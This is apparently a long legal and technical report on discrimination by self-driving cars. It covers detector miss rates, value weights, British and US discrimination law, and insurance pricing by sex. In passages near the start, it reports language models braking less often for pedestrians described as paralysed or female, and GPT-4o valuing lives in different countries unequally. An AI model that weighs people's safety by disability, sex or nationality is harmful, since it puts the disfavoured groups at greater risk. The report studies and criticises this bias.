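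Three of the models nearly always stopped. The fourth, Qwen-3, typically stopped about 70 per cent of the time, but only 61 per cent for women and 10 per cent for a pedestrian described as paralysed. All four models stopped less often for paralysed people, although Llama-3.1's rate fell only from almost 100 per cent to 95. GPT-4o's differences were around half a percentage point. The other gaps varied in direction. Mistral, for example, stopped slightly more often for women than for men.

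The team also showed photographs to models that can process images. In scenes where it had already judged that the pedestrian wanted to cross and the car needed to stop, Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7 per cent of the people it classed as fair-skinned and none of those it classed as dark-skinned. A model that stops so rarely in such scenes is unfit to drive, and that matters more than the gap between the two groups. Yoldas and colleagues also consider this test less robust than their text-based one, because the photographs differ in more than the pedestrian.

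Apart from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, the models were small enough to run inside a car. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. They do show that a system can develop such a difference without anyone intending it, and that changing one phrase is enough to reveal it.

### Exchange rates between lives

Other researchers have tried to measure how much a model values different people. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of lives in one country or another. They assumed that each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ, so that

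P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the utilities are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. The researchers then fitted a curve for each country that relates utility to the logarithm of the number of lives, and calculated how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. Suppose the utility of saving *N* people is ln *N* for one country and ln *N* + 0.7 for a second. Two lives in the first are then worth about one in the second.

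By this method, GPT-4o's exchange rates valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. These rates have the same form as value weights, although nobody at OpenAI wrote them. They could have come from the training text, later adjustments to the model or the way the questions were asked.

Similar experiments present models with the dilemmas of the Moral Machine survey. An early example is *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023). These experiments share the survey's main weakness, a forced choice between two groups with no option to treat them equally. Most people who were given that option chose equal treatment of men and women. In the initial tests for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models often refused to answer such dilemmas. If researchers reword the question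 until the model answers, they may record a choice the model would not otherwise make.

A model's ranking of countries also changes with the deployment context, according to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026). If two countries can switch order, an exchange rate between them measured in one experiment does not describe the model in general. This makes the published numbers somewhat less worrying, but it does not show that a model is safe, because a developer would have to test it again in the exact setting where it will be used.

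The models in these experiments answered questions about text or still images, and none was driving a vehicle or allocating medical care. The stopping tests are closer to a real use than the exchange rates, because researchers are building driving systems around such models, and those systems have to decide when to stop far more often than they have to choose who is killed.

### What a claimant would have to show

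A detector that misses some groups more often still applies the same software to everyone, so the natural claim is indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. If discrimination law covers pedestrians at all, a claimant in Britain would have to identify the practice, such as using a certain detector at night, and show that it disadvantaged both her group and her. A woman hit in the dark would need evidence that the car detected her late, not just that its brakes were poor, and the operator holds that evidence. Published tests of other detectors could show only that the problem is common.

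The gap is largest for children, who also have the weakest legal claim in Britain. Section 28 of the Equality Act excludes people under 18 from protection against age discrimination in services and public functions. A child's family would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, where liability depends on whether the operator took reasonable care.

The size of the gap is open to dispute because it depends on whether one counts detections or misses. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a practice deserves scrutiny if one group's success rate is less than four fifths of another's. On the averages of Li and colleagues, detectors found 56 per cent of children and 76 per cent of adults, a ratio of 0.74, which fails the rule. If a finished car detected 99.5 per cent of children and 99.9 per cent of adults in time, the ratio would be 0.996, which passes, but the car would miss children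 five times as often as adults. For a safety system, comparing failure rates is much more informative.

An operator that knew of a gap could cite the legitimate aim of safe transport and argue that small figures are harder for any camera to detect. The dispute would then be about whether the operator had alternatives. It could not simply assume that equal treatment reduces accuracy, since the detector with the lowest miss rate in the tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues also had the smallest differences by posture. It could also lower the confidence the software requires before reporting a pedestrian. Raising that threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 increased one detector's miss rate from 34 to 61 per cent. A lower threshold makes the car brake for more shadows, which annoys passengers and may cause rear collisions, so the operator could reasonably dispute where to set it. Its case against driving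 more slowly in the dark would be much weaker.

Sargeant and Magnusson's distinction between real differences and modelling errors does not help the operator here, because failing to detect a woman is an error even if the true risks of men and women differ.

The language models raise a different problem. When Qwen-3 stops for a pedestrian but drives on when only the word "paralysed" is added, the characteristic itself has changed the decision. That looks like direct disability discrimination, which British law does not allow a defendant to justify. The claimant would also have unusually good evidence, because an expert can rerun the same scene without the word, which is impossible with a human driver.

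### Testing for characteristics that nobody records

The simplest protection is to keep words about personal characteristics away from the model. On average, the models stopped more often when the description contained no such words. But checking that the protection works requires knowing the pedestrians' characteristics. GPT-4o refused to state the sex or ethnicity of people in photographs, a safeguard against profiling, so Yoldas and colleagues had to leave the model out of their image test for discrimination.

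European data protection law creates the same conflict on a larger scale. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of personal data, including data that reveal racial or ethnic origin or concern health, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not on the list, so a developer needs only an ordinary legal basis to test whether its detector misses children, or women at night. The conflict mainly affects tests for skin colour and disability. Attaching the label "Black" or "wheelchair user" to an identifiable person in a street photograph probably makes the data sensitive, although the photograph alone is not automatically so. Explicit consent is one exception, but a developer can hardly obtain it from everyone a test car passes.

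The EU has recently made such testing easier. Its AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the Act, appeared on 24 July 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports, and has been in force since 27 July. Its new Article 4a extends the permission to other AI systems and models. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the conditions for high-risk systems:

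- the processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias;
- other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the same purpose;
- the provider limits reuse and keeps the data secure;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

All of these conditions must be met. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for strict limits in January, according to the National Law Review. Separate proposals to amend the GDPR itself were still in the legislative process in July (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

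For a detector, the condition about other data could be hard to meet. Developers can generate artificial images of wheelchair users or film paid volunteers, and a regulator might expect them to try that first. Developers would answer that performance on artificial images does not prove performance on the street, which is a good answer if they have compared the two.

A carmaker also probably cannot rely on Article 4a for a driving system, because the AI Act as adopted in 2024 applies only a few of its provisions to the safety components of type-approved vehicles and leaves the rest to future vehicle legislation. The developer of a general-purpose language model has a clearer right to use Article 4a, though its model may never be used in driving. Article 4a also permits testing but does not require it. A carmaker has reason to test because it must show that the vehicle is safe and may have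 to justify unequal results in court.

Developers can avoid much of the conflict by separating testing from driving. They can label a fixed set of images by skin colour, measure the miss rates and delete the labels, without the car ever classifying anyone by skin colour on the road.

### Recognising whom to protect

To give children or disabled people protective treatment, a car must recognise them as such as well as detect them. Current research systems are far from reliable at recognising children. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) combines a camera with a laser scanner. In the updated version of the study, the best method has an average precision of 89.2 for adults, 32.1 for children and only 1.5 for distant children. Progress has been quick, since an earlier method scored 4.7 for children. The researchers suspect that a small child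 close to the camera looks much like a tall adult further away. The laser measures distance, so it could in principle tell the two apart, but the method uses the camera's label when the two sensors disagree.

Wheelchairs are a more promising case. For *PMMA* (2026), Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau filmed people with mobility aids in a Montreal car park and trained seven detectors on the images. The best scores were 72.2 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without an aid and 14.0 for people with canes, whom the software confused with other pedestrians. A shortage of training examples may therefore explain much of the very low wheelchair score on Argoverse 2. But the people in the Montreal wheelchairs were graduate students who did not need them, and the camera stood on a four-metre pole. In *SearchAD* (2026), general image-search models still found wheelchairs very poorly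 in ordinary driving images, with average precision between 0.2 and 8.7 per cent.

A camera cannot detect many disabilities, such as deafness, and recognising that a pedestrian is blind does not let a car predict what that person will do next. *Text to Blind Motion* (2024) notes that no earlier dataset of three-dimensional human movement included disabled people, and that blind pedestrians can move very differently from sighted ones.

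The AI Act also limits what a car may be designed to recognise. Article 5 bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. A car that estimated each pedestrian's race would probably break this ban, even if the purpose was to correct a detection gap. The ban has an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets, which helps developers who only want to test. Age and disability are not on the banned list. Software that infers them from a person's body or gait could count as high-risk biometric categorisation, although the exclusion for type-approved vehicles may apply too. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Recognising a wheelchair is easier to defend, because the software is identifying an object.

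The EU experts would allow extra protection for a group only if the car can detect it accurately and reliably. On the published results, wheelchair users might soon meet that condition, but children and people with canes do not. Mistaking a child for an adult is also much more serious than the reverse, because the child doesn't get the care that German law requires, whereas mistaking an adult for a child only delays the car by a few seconds. Until recognition improves, a car can protect children better by slowing down near every school and playground on its map, and by treating a pedestrian as a child whenever its classification is uncertain.

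## A pedestrian's discrimination claim under British and American law

A detector that misses some groups more often than others treats those groups worse, although nobody chose that result. A victim has less to prove if the developer wrote the unequal treatment into the software. Suppose a woman of 75 steps off the kerb in front of a driverless taxi carrying one passenger in a city. If the taxi brakes in its lane, it has a 0.5 chance of hitting her, with a severity of 0.6. If it swerves into a parked van, it has a 0.8 chance of injuring the passenger, with a severity of 0.25. The developer has given pedestrians over 70 a value weight of 0.6. Everyone else, including passengers of any age, has a weight of 1.

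| Age of the pedestrian | Score for staying in lane | Score for swerving | What the taxi does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | swerves |
| 75 | 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.20 | stays in its lane |

The taxi hits the woman, who survives with life-threatening injuries. If she had been 30, it would have swerved, and the expected harm would have been a third lower. An expert can rerun the software with only her age changed, so it is fairly easy to prove that her age decided the outcome. It is harder to find a law that forbids this, because the EU adopted its ban on weighting after Britain had left, and American federal law has no equivalent.

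### Whom she could sue in Britain

The pedestrian should get compensation without having to allege discrimination. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated car pays for injuries that the car causes while driving itself, and the victim does not have to prove fault. The insurer can reduce the payment if she was partly to blame for stepping out. She would receive the same amount if a faulty brake had caused the injury. A discrimination claim could add compensation for injury to feelings, a public finding that the weight given to personal characteristics was unlawful, and perhaps an order to remove it from the whole fleet.

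The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility for a driverless taxi between two bodies. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the carmaker or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A separate operator handles other tasks, including keeping the vehicle roadworthy and responding to breakdowns, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. This division complicates the pedestrian's claim because the Equality Act binds the company that provides the taxi service, but another company may have chosen the weight. She could try to claim against the developer under section 112 of the Equality Act, which forbids knowingly helping someone else to discriminate.

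So far the taxi would also have a person behind the wheel. Britain opened a permit scheme for driverless taxis in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service did not use it, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). Wayve supplies the cars for Uber. They are licensed as private hire vehicles, which by law must have a human driver.

### Does the Equality Act protect a pedestrian?

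The *Equality Act 2010 handbook for advisers* (2020) lists the contexts in which the Act applies: services, public functions, premises, work, education and associations. A pedestrian has to bring her claim under services or public functions.

Section 29 of the *Equality Act 2010* first protects people who require a service, meaning those who want to obtain or use it. The woman on the kerb did not want a taxi, but section 29(2) also forbids a provider, "in providing the service", to discriminate against "a person" in the terms of the service, by ending it, or by subjecting that person to "any other detriment". She could argue that driving is how a taxi company provides its service and that being run over is a detriment. The next subsection, on harassment, protects only people who require or receive the service, which suggests that Parliament deliberately left that limit out of section 29(2).

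The company would answer that the first two items on the list make sense only for customers, so the third should cover only customers too. Otherwise, it would argue, discrimination law would govern how every delivery driver treats cyclists. The pedestrian's reading fits the words of the third item well, but the company's reading fits the rest of the section better. A court would probably hesitate to extend the Act this far.

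Section 29(6) of the Equality Act 2010 forbids "anything that constitutes discrimination" in the exercise of a public function, and the victim does not have to be a customer. But section 31 gives "public function" the same narrow meaning as in the Human Rights Act 1998. In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), the House of Lords held that a private care home was not performing a public function even though the council paid for a resident's place. Parliament later changed the rule for care homes, but the court's reasoning would still help a commercial taxi company defend itself against a pedestrian's claim.

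A council that ran its own driverless shuttle might also fall outside section 29(6), which does not cover public functions that consist of providing a service. The Act's explanatory notes give law enforcement and tax collection as functions that involve no service. *Discrimination in the Provision of Public Services and Functions* points out that this may be too sweeping, since courts have treated some police work and tax relief as services. A pedestrian hit by a driverless police car on patrol would therefore have a stronger claim than one hit by a driverless bus, even if both vehicles ran the same software and the collisions were the same.

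### What changes because age discrimination can be justified

If a court decided that the Act did protect her, she would already have shown direct discrimination. Under section 136, the company has to disprove discrimination once a claimant presents facts from which a court could infer it, and the rerun of the software provides those facts. She would win at this point if the value weight that disadvantaged her were based on sex, but because it is based on age, the company can still argue that the weight is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

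The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination therefore matters less for age than for other characteristics. If the developer had discounted slow walkers and never mentioned age, the woman would claim indirect discrimination under section 19, and the company would have to pass a proportionality test worded almost the same as the one for direct age discrimination. Showing that a rule is only indirectly linked to a characteristic helps a developer a great deal in a sex discrimination case but much less in an age case, though in employment cases the courts do accept a wider range of aims for indirect discrimination than for direct.

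The company's best aim would be to save years of life, but its weights do not fit that aim. A British woman of 75 can expect to live about 13 more years and a woman of 30 about 53. Weighting only by remaining years would give the older woman about 0.25, and counting every life equally would give her 1, but the software gives her 0.6. It also gives full weight to a passenger of 90, who probably has fewer years left than the woman in the road.

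A more careful developer could correct both faults. The court would then have to decide whether saving years of life can justify running over a 75-year-old to spare a passenger a less severe injury. The company would probably lose, because the harm to the pedestrian is about as serious as harm can be and because lower speeds would be a less discriminatory way to save years of life, as with the Dutch weights.

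The same test should allow the taxi to leave extra room for pedestrians who look over 70, much as it would for someone with a walking frame. A developer who gave women more room would have to rely on the narrower positive action rules.

### Claims against the government

The minister who authorises the taxi exercises a public function. Section 149 of the Equality Act requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached this duty by using facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The court thought this understandable, but held that the police still had to meet their own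 duty.

A minister who approved the taxi without asking how it valued older pedestrians would be in a similar position. The woman could ask a court to review the decision, though a breach of section 149 would not entitle her to damages. The duty concerns only how an authority decides, so if the minister had studied the weight carefully and approved it anyway, the woman would have to argue that the approval itself was discriminatory under section 29(6).

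She could also rely on the Human Rights Act, which forbids public authorities to violate the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 of the Convention, on the right to life, requires states to take steps to protect people's lives. In *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v Romania* (2019), a case about a man who survived a serious car crash, the European Court of Human Rights confirmed that these steps include having rules that keep people safe on the road. It found that Romania had not violated Article 2 but accepted that the article can apply to someone who survives life-threatening injuries.

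Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the other Convention rights. Its list of grounds includes sex and race and ends with "other status", which the court has interpreted as including age. A claimant has to prove only that her complaint falls within the scope of Article 2, not that the state violated it. The state then has to give an objective and reasonable justification for the difference in treatment. For race and sex, the court demands very weighty reasons. In *British Gurkha Welfare Society v United Kingdom* (2016), a case about army pensions, the court observed that it had not so far treated age as equally suspect. But pensions involve money, and a state would surely need better reasons to approve software that gives less weight to a person's risk of death.

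The Human Rights Act might help her even against the taxi company. Under section 3, courts must interpret legislation compatibly with Convention rights as far as possible. She could argue that this favours the wider reading of "a person" in section 29(2) of the Equality Act. However, a court might decide that compensation from the insurer and a review of the minister's decision already protect her adequately.

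### The York workshop and the Law Commissions

The British government had been warned of such problems before it legislated. In November 2019, 20 people from universities, industry and government met at the University of York to discuss whether cars should detect protected characteristics and act on them. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Automated Vehicles & Discrimination* (2020) reports that they concluded the technology could not yet do this. Software would have to infer characteristics from proxies such as a wheelchair, and would sometimes be wrong. The participants preferred that cars accurately predict where people would move, and thought that cars should make everyone safer without targeting "specific people for better safety outcomes".

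That advice would rule out both the taxi's discount for older people and a bonus for them. The participants did not treat the advice as permanent. They thought deliberately adjusting the software might produce better results once more data became available.

The report left two kinds of discrimination to the courts: discrimination that does not affect safety, and discrimination that improves it. For example, a taxi company might avoid a district with a lot of vandalism where many residents belong to ethnic minorities. The woman's case fits neither category if only her own safety counts, because the weight made her less safe. But the report does not specify whose safety has to improve, so a developer could claim that the weight made people safer on average even though it harmed her. That claim is false for her accident, because the weight increased the total expected harm.

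The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (2022), the official bodies that propose legal reforms, reviewed the law on automated vehicles for the government. They recommended that a company seeking authorisation should submit an equality impact assessment with its safety case. An honest assessment would have disclosed the weight of 0.6 before the taxi entered service. The government has not yet decided what applicants must provide and plans a separate consultation on the authorisation process.

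### The draft safety principles of 2026

The Automated Vehicles Act requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles and to have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make roads safer than they would otherwise be. A fleet could meet both aims while making one group less safe, as it could under the EU's test of overall risk.

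The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a ten-principle draft of the statement. Under Principle 6, vehicles should improve safety "for all" and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 is that they should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

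The taxi's weight would conflict with both principles, because treating a woman's injuries as 60 per cent as important as a younger person's is not considerate. But principle 6 is weaker than its introduction, in which the department writes that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. The word "disproportionate" in principle 6 allows some groups to face more risk if the increase is moderate. It is also unclear whether "group of road users" means people who travel in the same way, such as cyclists, or extends to older pedestrians, though the list in principle 7 supports the wider meaning.

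In a 2025 call for evidence, the government proposed a separate principle on equality and fairness. Of the 59 people and organisations that answered the question about it, 85 per cent were in favour. Opponents argued that equality was irrelevant to road safety or that the emerging UN rules already covered it. The draft has no separate equality principle and does not mention protected characteristics, although the department presents principles 6 and 7 as its response.

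The Department for Transport received 80 responses to that call, 65 of them from organisations. Its breakdown lists no disability group and no academic institution. A disability organisation could have chosen another category, such as safety and road user groups, which supplied 11 responses. Even so, the responses are a weak basis for principles meant to protect disabled people. Some respondents did ask whether cars would recognise wheelchair users and people with guide dogs, and noted that older adults are over-represented among pedestrians killed.

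Some of the suggestions would have helped a claimant. Several respondents wanted officials to record the protected characteristics of people involved in collisions, which would show whether a fleet hits older people unusually often. Others wanted a principle on explainability, so that companies would have to show why a car acted as it did, but the department decided to deal with explainability elsewhere. The draft gives an injured person no right to sue, but a court could treat the principles as evidence of how a competent car should behave.

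The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), and no final text has followed. Lightwood, a transport minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that it would receive the final statement in 2027. Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect.

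### The Highway Code's hierarchy of road users

Human drivers in Britain already have to treat some people with more care than others. Since January 2022, the Highway Code has contained a hierarchy of road users, with those most at risk in a collision at the top. Under Rule H1, the people in charge of the most dangerous vehicles have the greatest responsibility for reducing danger. The rule lists pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders and motorcyclists as the most likely to be injured, and adds that children, older adults and disabled people are more at risk. Principle 7 of the draft uses some of this wording, and under principle 1 automated vehicles are to follow the Code.

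The York workshop wanted cars to make everybody safer without singling anyone out, whereas the Highway Code's hierarchy openly singles people out. As with the German duty of care, the two are easy to reconcile in ordinary traffic, where slowing down helps everyone. In the woman's case, the hierarchy gives a reason to prefer the passenger's smaller injury, since the taxi brought the danger and gave the passenger some protection, but it does not assign a value to anyone's life or tell a driver whom to hit. A claimant can cite a breach of the Code in court, although a breach is not automatically unlawful.

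### The American Constitution

If the same accident happened in an American city, the woman might first turn to the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. The amendment binds governments, not private companies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a privately owned electricity company was not part of the state, even though the state licensed and heavily regulated it. A court would almost certainly reach the same conclusion about a taxi company with a state permit. The Constitution would apply if a city transit agency ran the vehicle, or if state law required the weight.

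A court would then examine the weight more or less strictly depending on the characteristic. The table compares this scrutiny with the Equality Act's rules for weights that reduce a person's protection.

| Basis of the weight | Equality Act, if it protects pedestrians | US Constitution, if a public agency runs the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Race | unlawful | must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
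| Sex | unlawful | must be substantially related to an important interest |
| Age | lawful if proportionate | must be rationally related to a legitimate interest |
| Disability | unlawful | must be rationally related to a legitimate interest |

The least demanding test is easy for a government to pass. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced state police officers to retire at 50, although the officer who sued was in excellent health. It was enough that fitness generally declines with age. A city that wanted to save years of life could therefore win in the United States with an argument that would probably fail in Britain. The pedestrian could reply that courts apply the strictest test when a classification burdens a fundamental right, and that life is the most fundamental right. Courts have not yet tested that argument against driving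 software.

Disabled people have sometimes won under the same test. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the court struck down a city's requirement that a home for people with intellectual disabilities get a special permit, because the requirement appeared to rest on prejudice. A court might also infer prejudice if an AI system gave disabled people's lives less weight.

It is harder for a government to justify using sex, even with accurate statistics. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and defended this with figures showing that police had arrested 2 per cent of young men and 0.18 per cent of young women for drunk driving. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court found the link between sex and drunk driving too weak to justify the law. Injury statistics might be stronger evidence than those arrest figures, but a public agency would still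 have to explain why its software could not measure speed, impact angle or vehicle size instead.

### Federal and state civil rights laws

American civil rights statutes bind private companies, but mainly in their dealings with particular groups, such as workers and customers. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers places such as hotels and restaurants, and does not prohibit age discrimination. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) entitles disabled people to the full and equal enjoyment of private transport services, which helps disabled passengers more than disabled pedestrians. None of these laws gives a 75-year-old pedestrian a plausible claim against a private taxi company.

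She would have more options if the operator received federal money. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 prohibits age discrimination in federally funded programmes, but it allows them to use age where their normal operation requires it, and private claimants can obtain only an order to stop the discrimination. Federal transit law forbids recipients of transit grants to discriminate by age, sex, race or disability, though it relies mainly on the government for enforcement.

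A disabled pedestrian would have a stronger claim against a city. Title II of the ADA forbids public bodies to exclude disabled people from their services or discriminate against them. In *Barden v. Sacramento* (2002), a federal appeals court held that this covers pavements, so the law already protects disabled people as pedestrians. If a city's driverless bus gave wheelchair users a lower weight, a court would readily call that discrimination.

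State law may go further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles people to equal treatment in all business establishments, and California courts have applied it to some characteristics that the Act does not list. But in *White v. Square* (2019), the state's supreme court made the right to sue depend on an intention to use the business's services. A pedestrian has no such intention, so she would face much the same difficulty as under section 29 in Britain.

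Her claim concerns disparate treatment, because the software uses age openly. A pedestrian whom a car detected too late because its software misses some groups more often than others would need a disparate-impact claim, and the federal government has been withdrawing support for such claims. In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its regulations against neutral practices with racially unequal effects in programmes it funds. The housing department proposed a similar repeal in January 2026.

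Private individuals lost little when the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations, since the Supreme Court had already decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that they could not sue under such regulations. The government lost a way to act against a federally funded transport operator whose vehicles repeatedly failed to detect people of one race. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so disparate-impact claims remain available where Congress has provided for them, as it has in employment.

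### Federal guidance on conflicts between road users

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, addressed decisions like the taxi's in its 2016 *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. NHTSA recognised that a car can sometimes protect one person "only at the cost of the safety of another person", and warned that software may contain an ethical rule even if nobody intended one. Manufacturers were to make such decisions consciously, develop them transparently with regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users, and reach results that were "broadly acceptable".

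This guidance was voluntary and did not prohibit any particular weight. A developer who openly gave older people less weight would have satisfied the call for conscious decisions. Whether the result was broadly acceptable would have depended on whom the developer asked. In *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for an American disability rights organisation, Moura (2022) objects to letting majority opinion decide what a car should do in a crash unless minority rights are fully protected. Moura also warns that software which estimates people's chances of survival could disadvantage disabled people.

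The following year, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* replaced the 2016 policy. It listed 12 safety elements for companies to consider, again voluntarily, and left out ethical considerations. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The woman could learn from such a report where the taxi was and how fast it was going, but not how the software had valued her.

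### What product liability adds

In the United States, the pedestrian's best claim against a private company is probably that the taxi was a defective product. She can bring this claim even if she was never the company's customer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's supreme court extended strict product liability to bystanders, reasoning that they may deserve even more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a car first.

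In many states she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. That is unusually easy here, because the developer could have set her weight to 1, which costs nothing and would have reduced the expected harm in her accident from 0.30 to 0.20. The company could argue that the weight should be judged over all the situations the taxi meets, but whenever the weight changes a decision that would otherwise be based on expected harm alone, the taxi takes the more harmful option. A jury might also award punitive damages, as one did against Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank after evidence suggested that the company had put savings ahead of safety.

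A pedestrian suing in product liability does not need to prove discrimination, but for the same reason product liability does not protect equality as such. A design that made the roads safer on average by exposing older people to more risk would be harder to challenge. British product liability law raises a similar difficulty because its test is whether a product is as safe as people generally are entitled to expect. A court could decide that the public is entitled to expect equal concern for everyone's safety, but that would be a new development in the law.

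Courts base compensation partly on lost earnings, and a retired woman has few to lose, so this may even encourage companies to give her a lower weight. The same calculation could make cars more cautious in rich districts. If a death at 30 cost the company $5 million and a death at 75 cost it $1.5 million, software that minimised payouts would give the older woman 0.3 times the weight of the younger person. Punitive damages could reverse this incentive, but only if someone discovered the weighting.

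Moura argues that preventing bias should take priority over correcting it after a crash, and that the people most affected should not bear the burden of proof. The brief proposes audits by independent experts and by disabled people. An auditor with access to the taxi's software could have simulated the scene once with a 30-year-old pedestrian and once with a 75-year-old before the company put the taxi on the road.

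## Insurance pricing by sex, age and disability

Insurers charged people according to group statistics long before anyone wrote software to predict who would be hurt in a crash. In February 2011, a father wrote in The Times' *You want car insurance?* (2011) that insuring his 20-year-old daughter to drive his car would cost £1,500, but would cost £2,300 if she were a boy. Four days later, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the rule that allowed insurers to charge men and women different prices. Insurers across Europe still charge by age. A developer who wants a car to predict injuries from a pedestrian's age or sex can therefore find insurance precedents both for and against doing so.

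### Two ideas of a fair premium

Risk classification means sorting customers into groups by what the insurer can observe about them and charging each group a different price. Oxera's *Risk-based pricing* (2018) describes how underwriters use information about a customer to estimate the likelihood and size of a claim. A premium that equals the expected cost of the customer's claims is called actuarially fair. The rival ideal is solidarity, under which everyone in the pool pays the same and shares the cost of all claims. Bennett, Hilary and colleagues (2008), a working party of actuaries, hold in *Free Market Pricing* that free pricing is generally more efficient, but accept that society may object to price differences based on age, sex or disability.

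Suppose an insurer has 100 low-risk drivers, who each cost it an average of £400 a year in claims, and 100 high-risk drivers, who each cost it an average of £800. Half of the low-risk drivers would pay up to £550 for cover and the other half up to £650, while the high-risk drivers would pay up to £1,000. The table excludes the insurer's expenses and profit.

| | Low-risk premium | High-risk premium | Subsidy from each low-risk driver |
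|---|---|---|---|
| Separate premiums | £400 | £800 | none |
| One pooled premium | £600 | £600 | £200 |
| After half of the low-risk drivers leave | £667 | £667 | £267 |
| After all of them leave | no cover | £800 | none |

At the pooled premium of £600, the low-risk drivers who would pay no more than £550 drop their cover. The insurer then has to charge £667, and the remaining low-risk drivers leave too. The high-risk drivers end up paying what they would have paid under separate premiums, and the low-risk drivers lose cover they would gladly have bought for £400. Economists call this adverse selection.

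Real pools do not always unravel like this. Drivers must by law have liability insurance, so low-risk drivers can leave only by giving up the car. *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) cites several researchers who consider the threat exaggerated, but also studies that found higher motor premiums after Montana and Michigan banned pricing by sex. Competition can break up a pool faster than customers' reluctance to pay. If a rival can identify the low-risk drivers, it can offer them cover for £450 and leave the first insurer with the high-risk ones. A ban that binds every insurer prevents this, which is why pooling usually needs legislation.

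Separate premiums also pool risk, because careful drivers within each group pay for careless ones. An insurer with better data could divide the groups further. What counts as a customer's "own" risk therefore depends on how much the insurer knows, and someone has to decide which facts it may use.

### The Test-Achats case

Directive 2004/113 requires equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services. Under Article 5(1), insurers' use of sex in calculating premiums and benefits must not lead to different amounts for individuals in contracts concluded after 21 December 2007. According to Birkbeck's *What is the point of banning discrimination on grounds of sex*, one likely reason for the rule was the European Commission's concern that insurers paid women smaller private pension annuities because women live longer.

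EUR-Charts (2011) records that the national governments added an exemption while negotiating the directive. Article 5(2) let a member state permit proportionate differences where sex was "a determining factor in the assessment of risk" and the statistics were relevant and accurate. The state had to ensure the data were published and to review its decision after five years.

Belgium used the exemption for life insurance. The consumer association Test-Achats and two men, Yann van Vugt and Charles Basselier, asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the law. *Injustice by Generalization* (Schanze, 2013) reports that the men were paying more for life insurance than women of the same age and health. The Belgian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the exemption itself was valid, and this referral became *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others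 v Conseil des ministres* (2011).

The Council, which represents the governments, defended the exemption by arguing that men and women may not be in comparable situations, because their risks differ, and that equal treatment requires the same treatment only for comparable cases. The court replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the measure that draws the distinction. The directive's purpose in insurance was to introduce unisex premiums, and its preamble described Article 5(2) as an exemption from them. The lawmakers had therefore already treated men and women as comparable.

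EU lawmakers could have introduced the ban on sex-based insurance pricing gradually. But Article 5(2) had no end date, so a state could review its exemption after five years and keep it indefinitely. The court held that a permanent exemption worked against the directive's aim and was incompatible with the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits sex discrimination and requires equality between men and women. It declared Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012.

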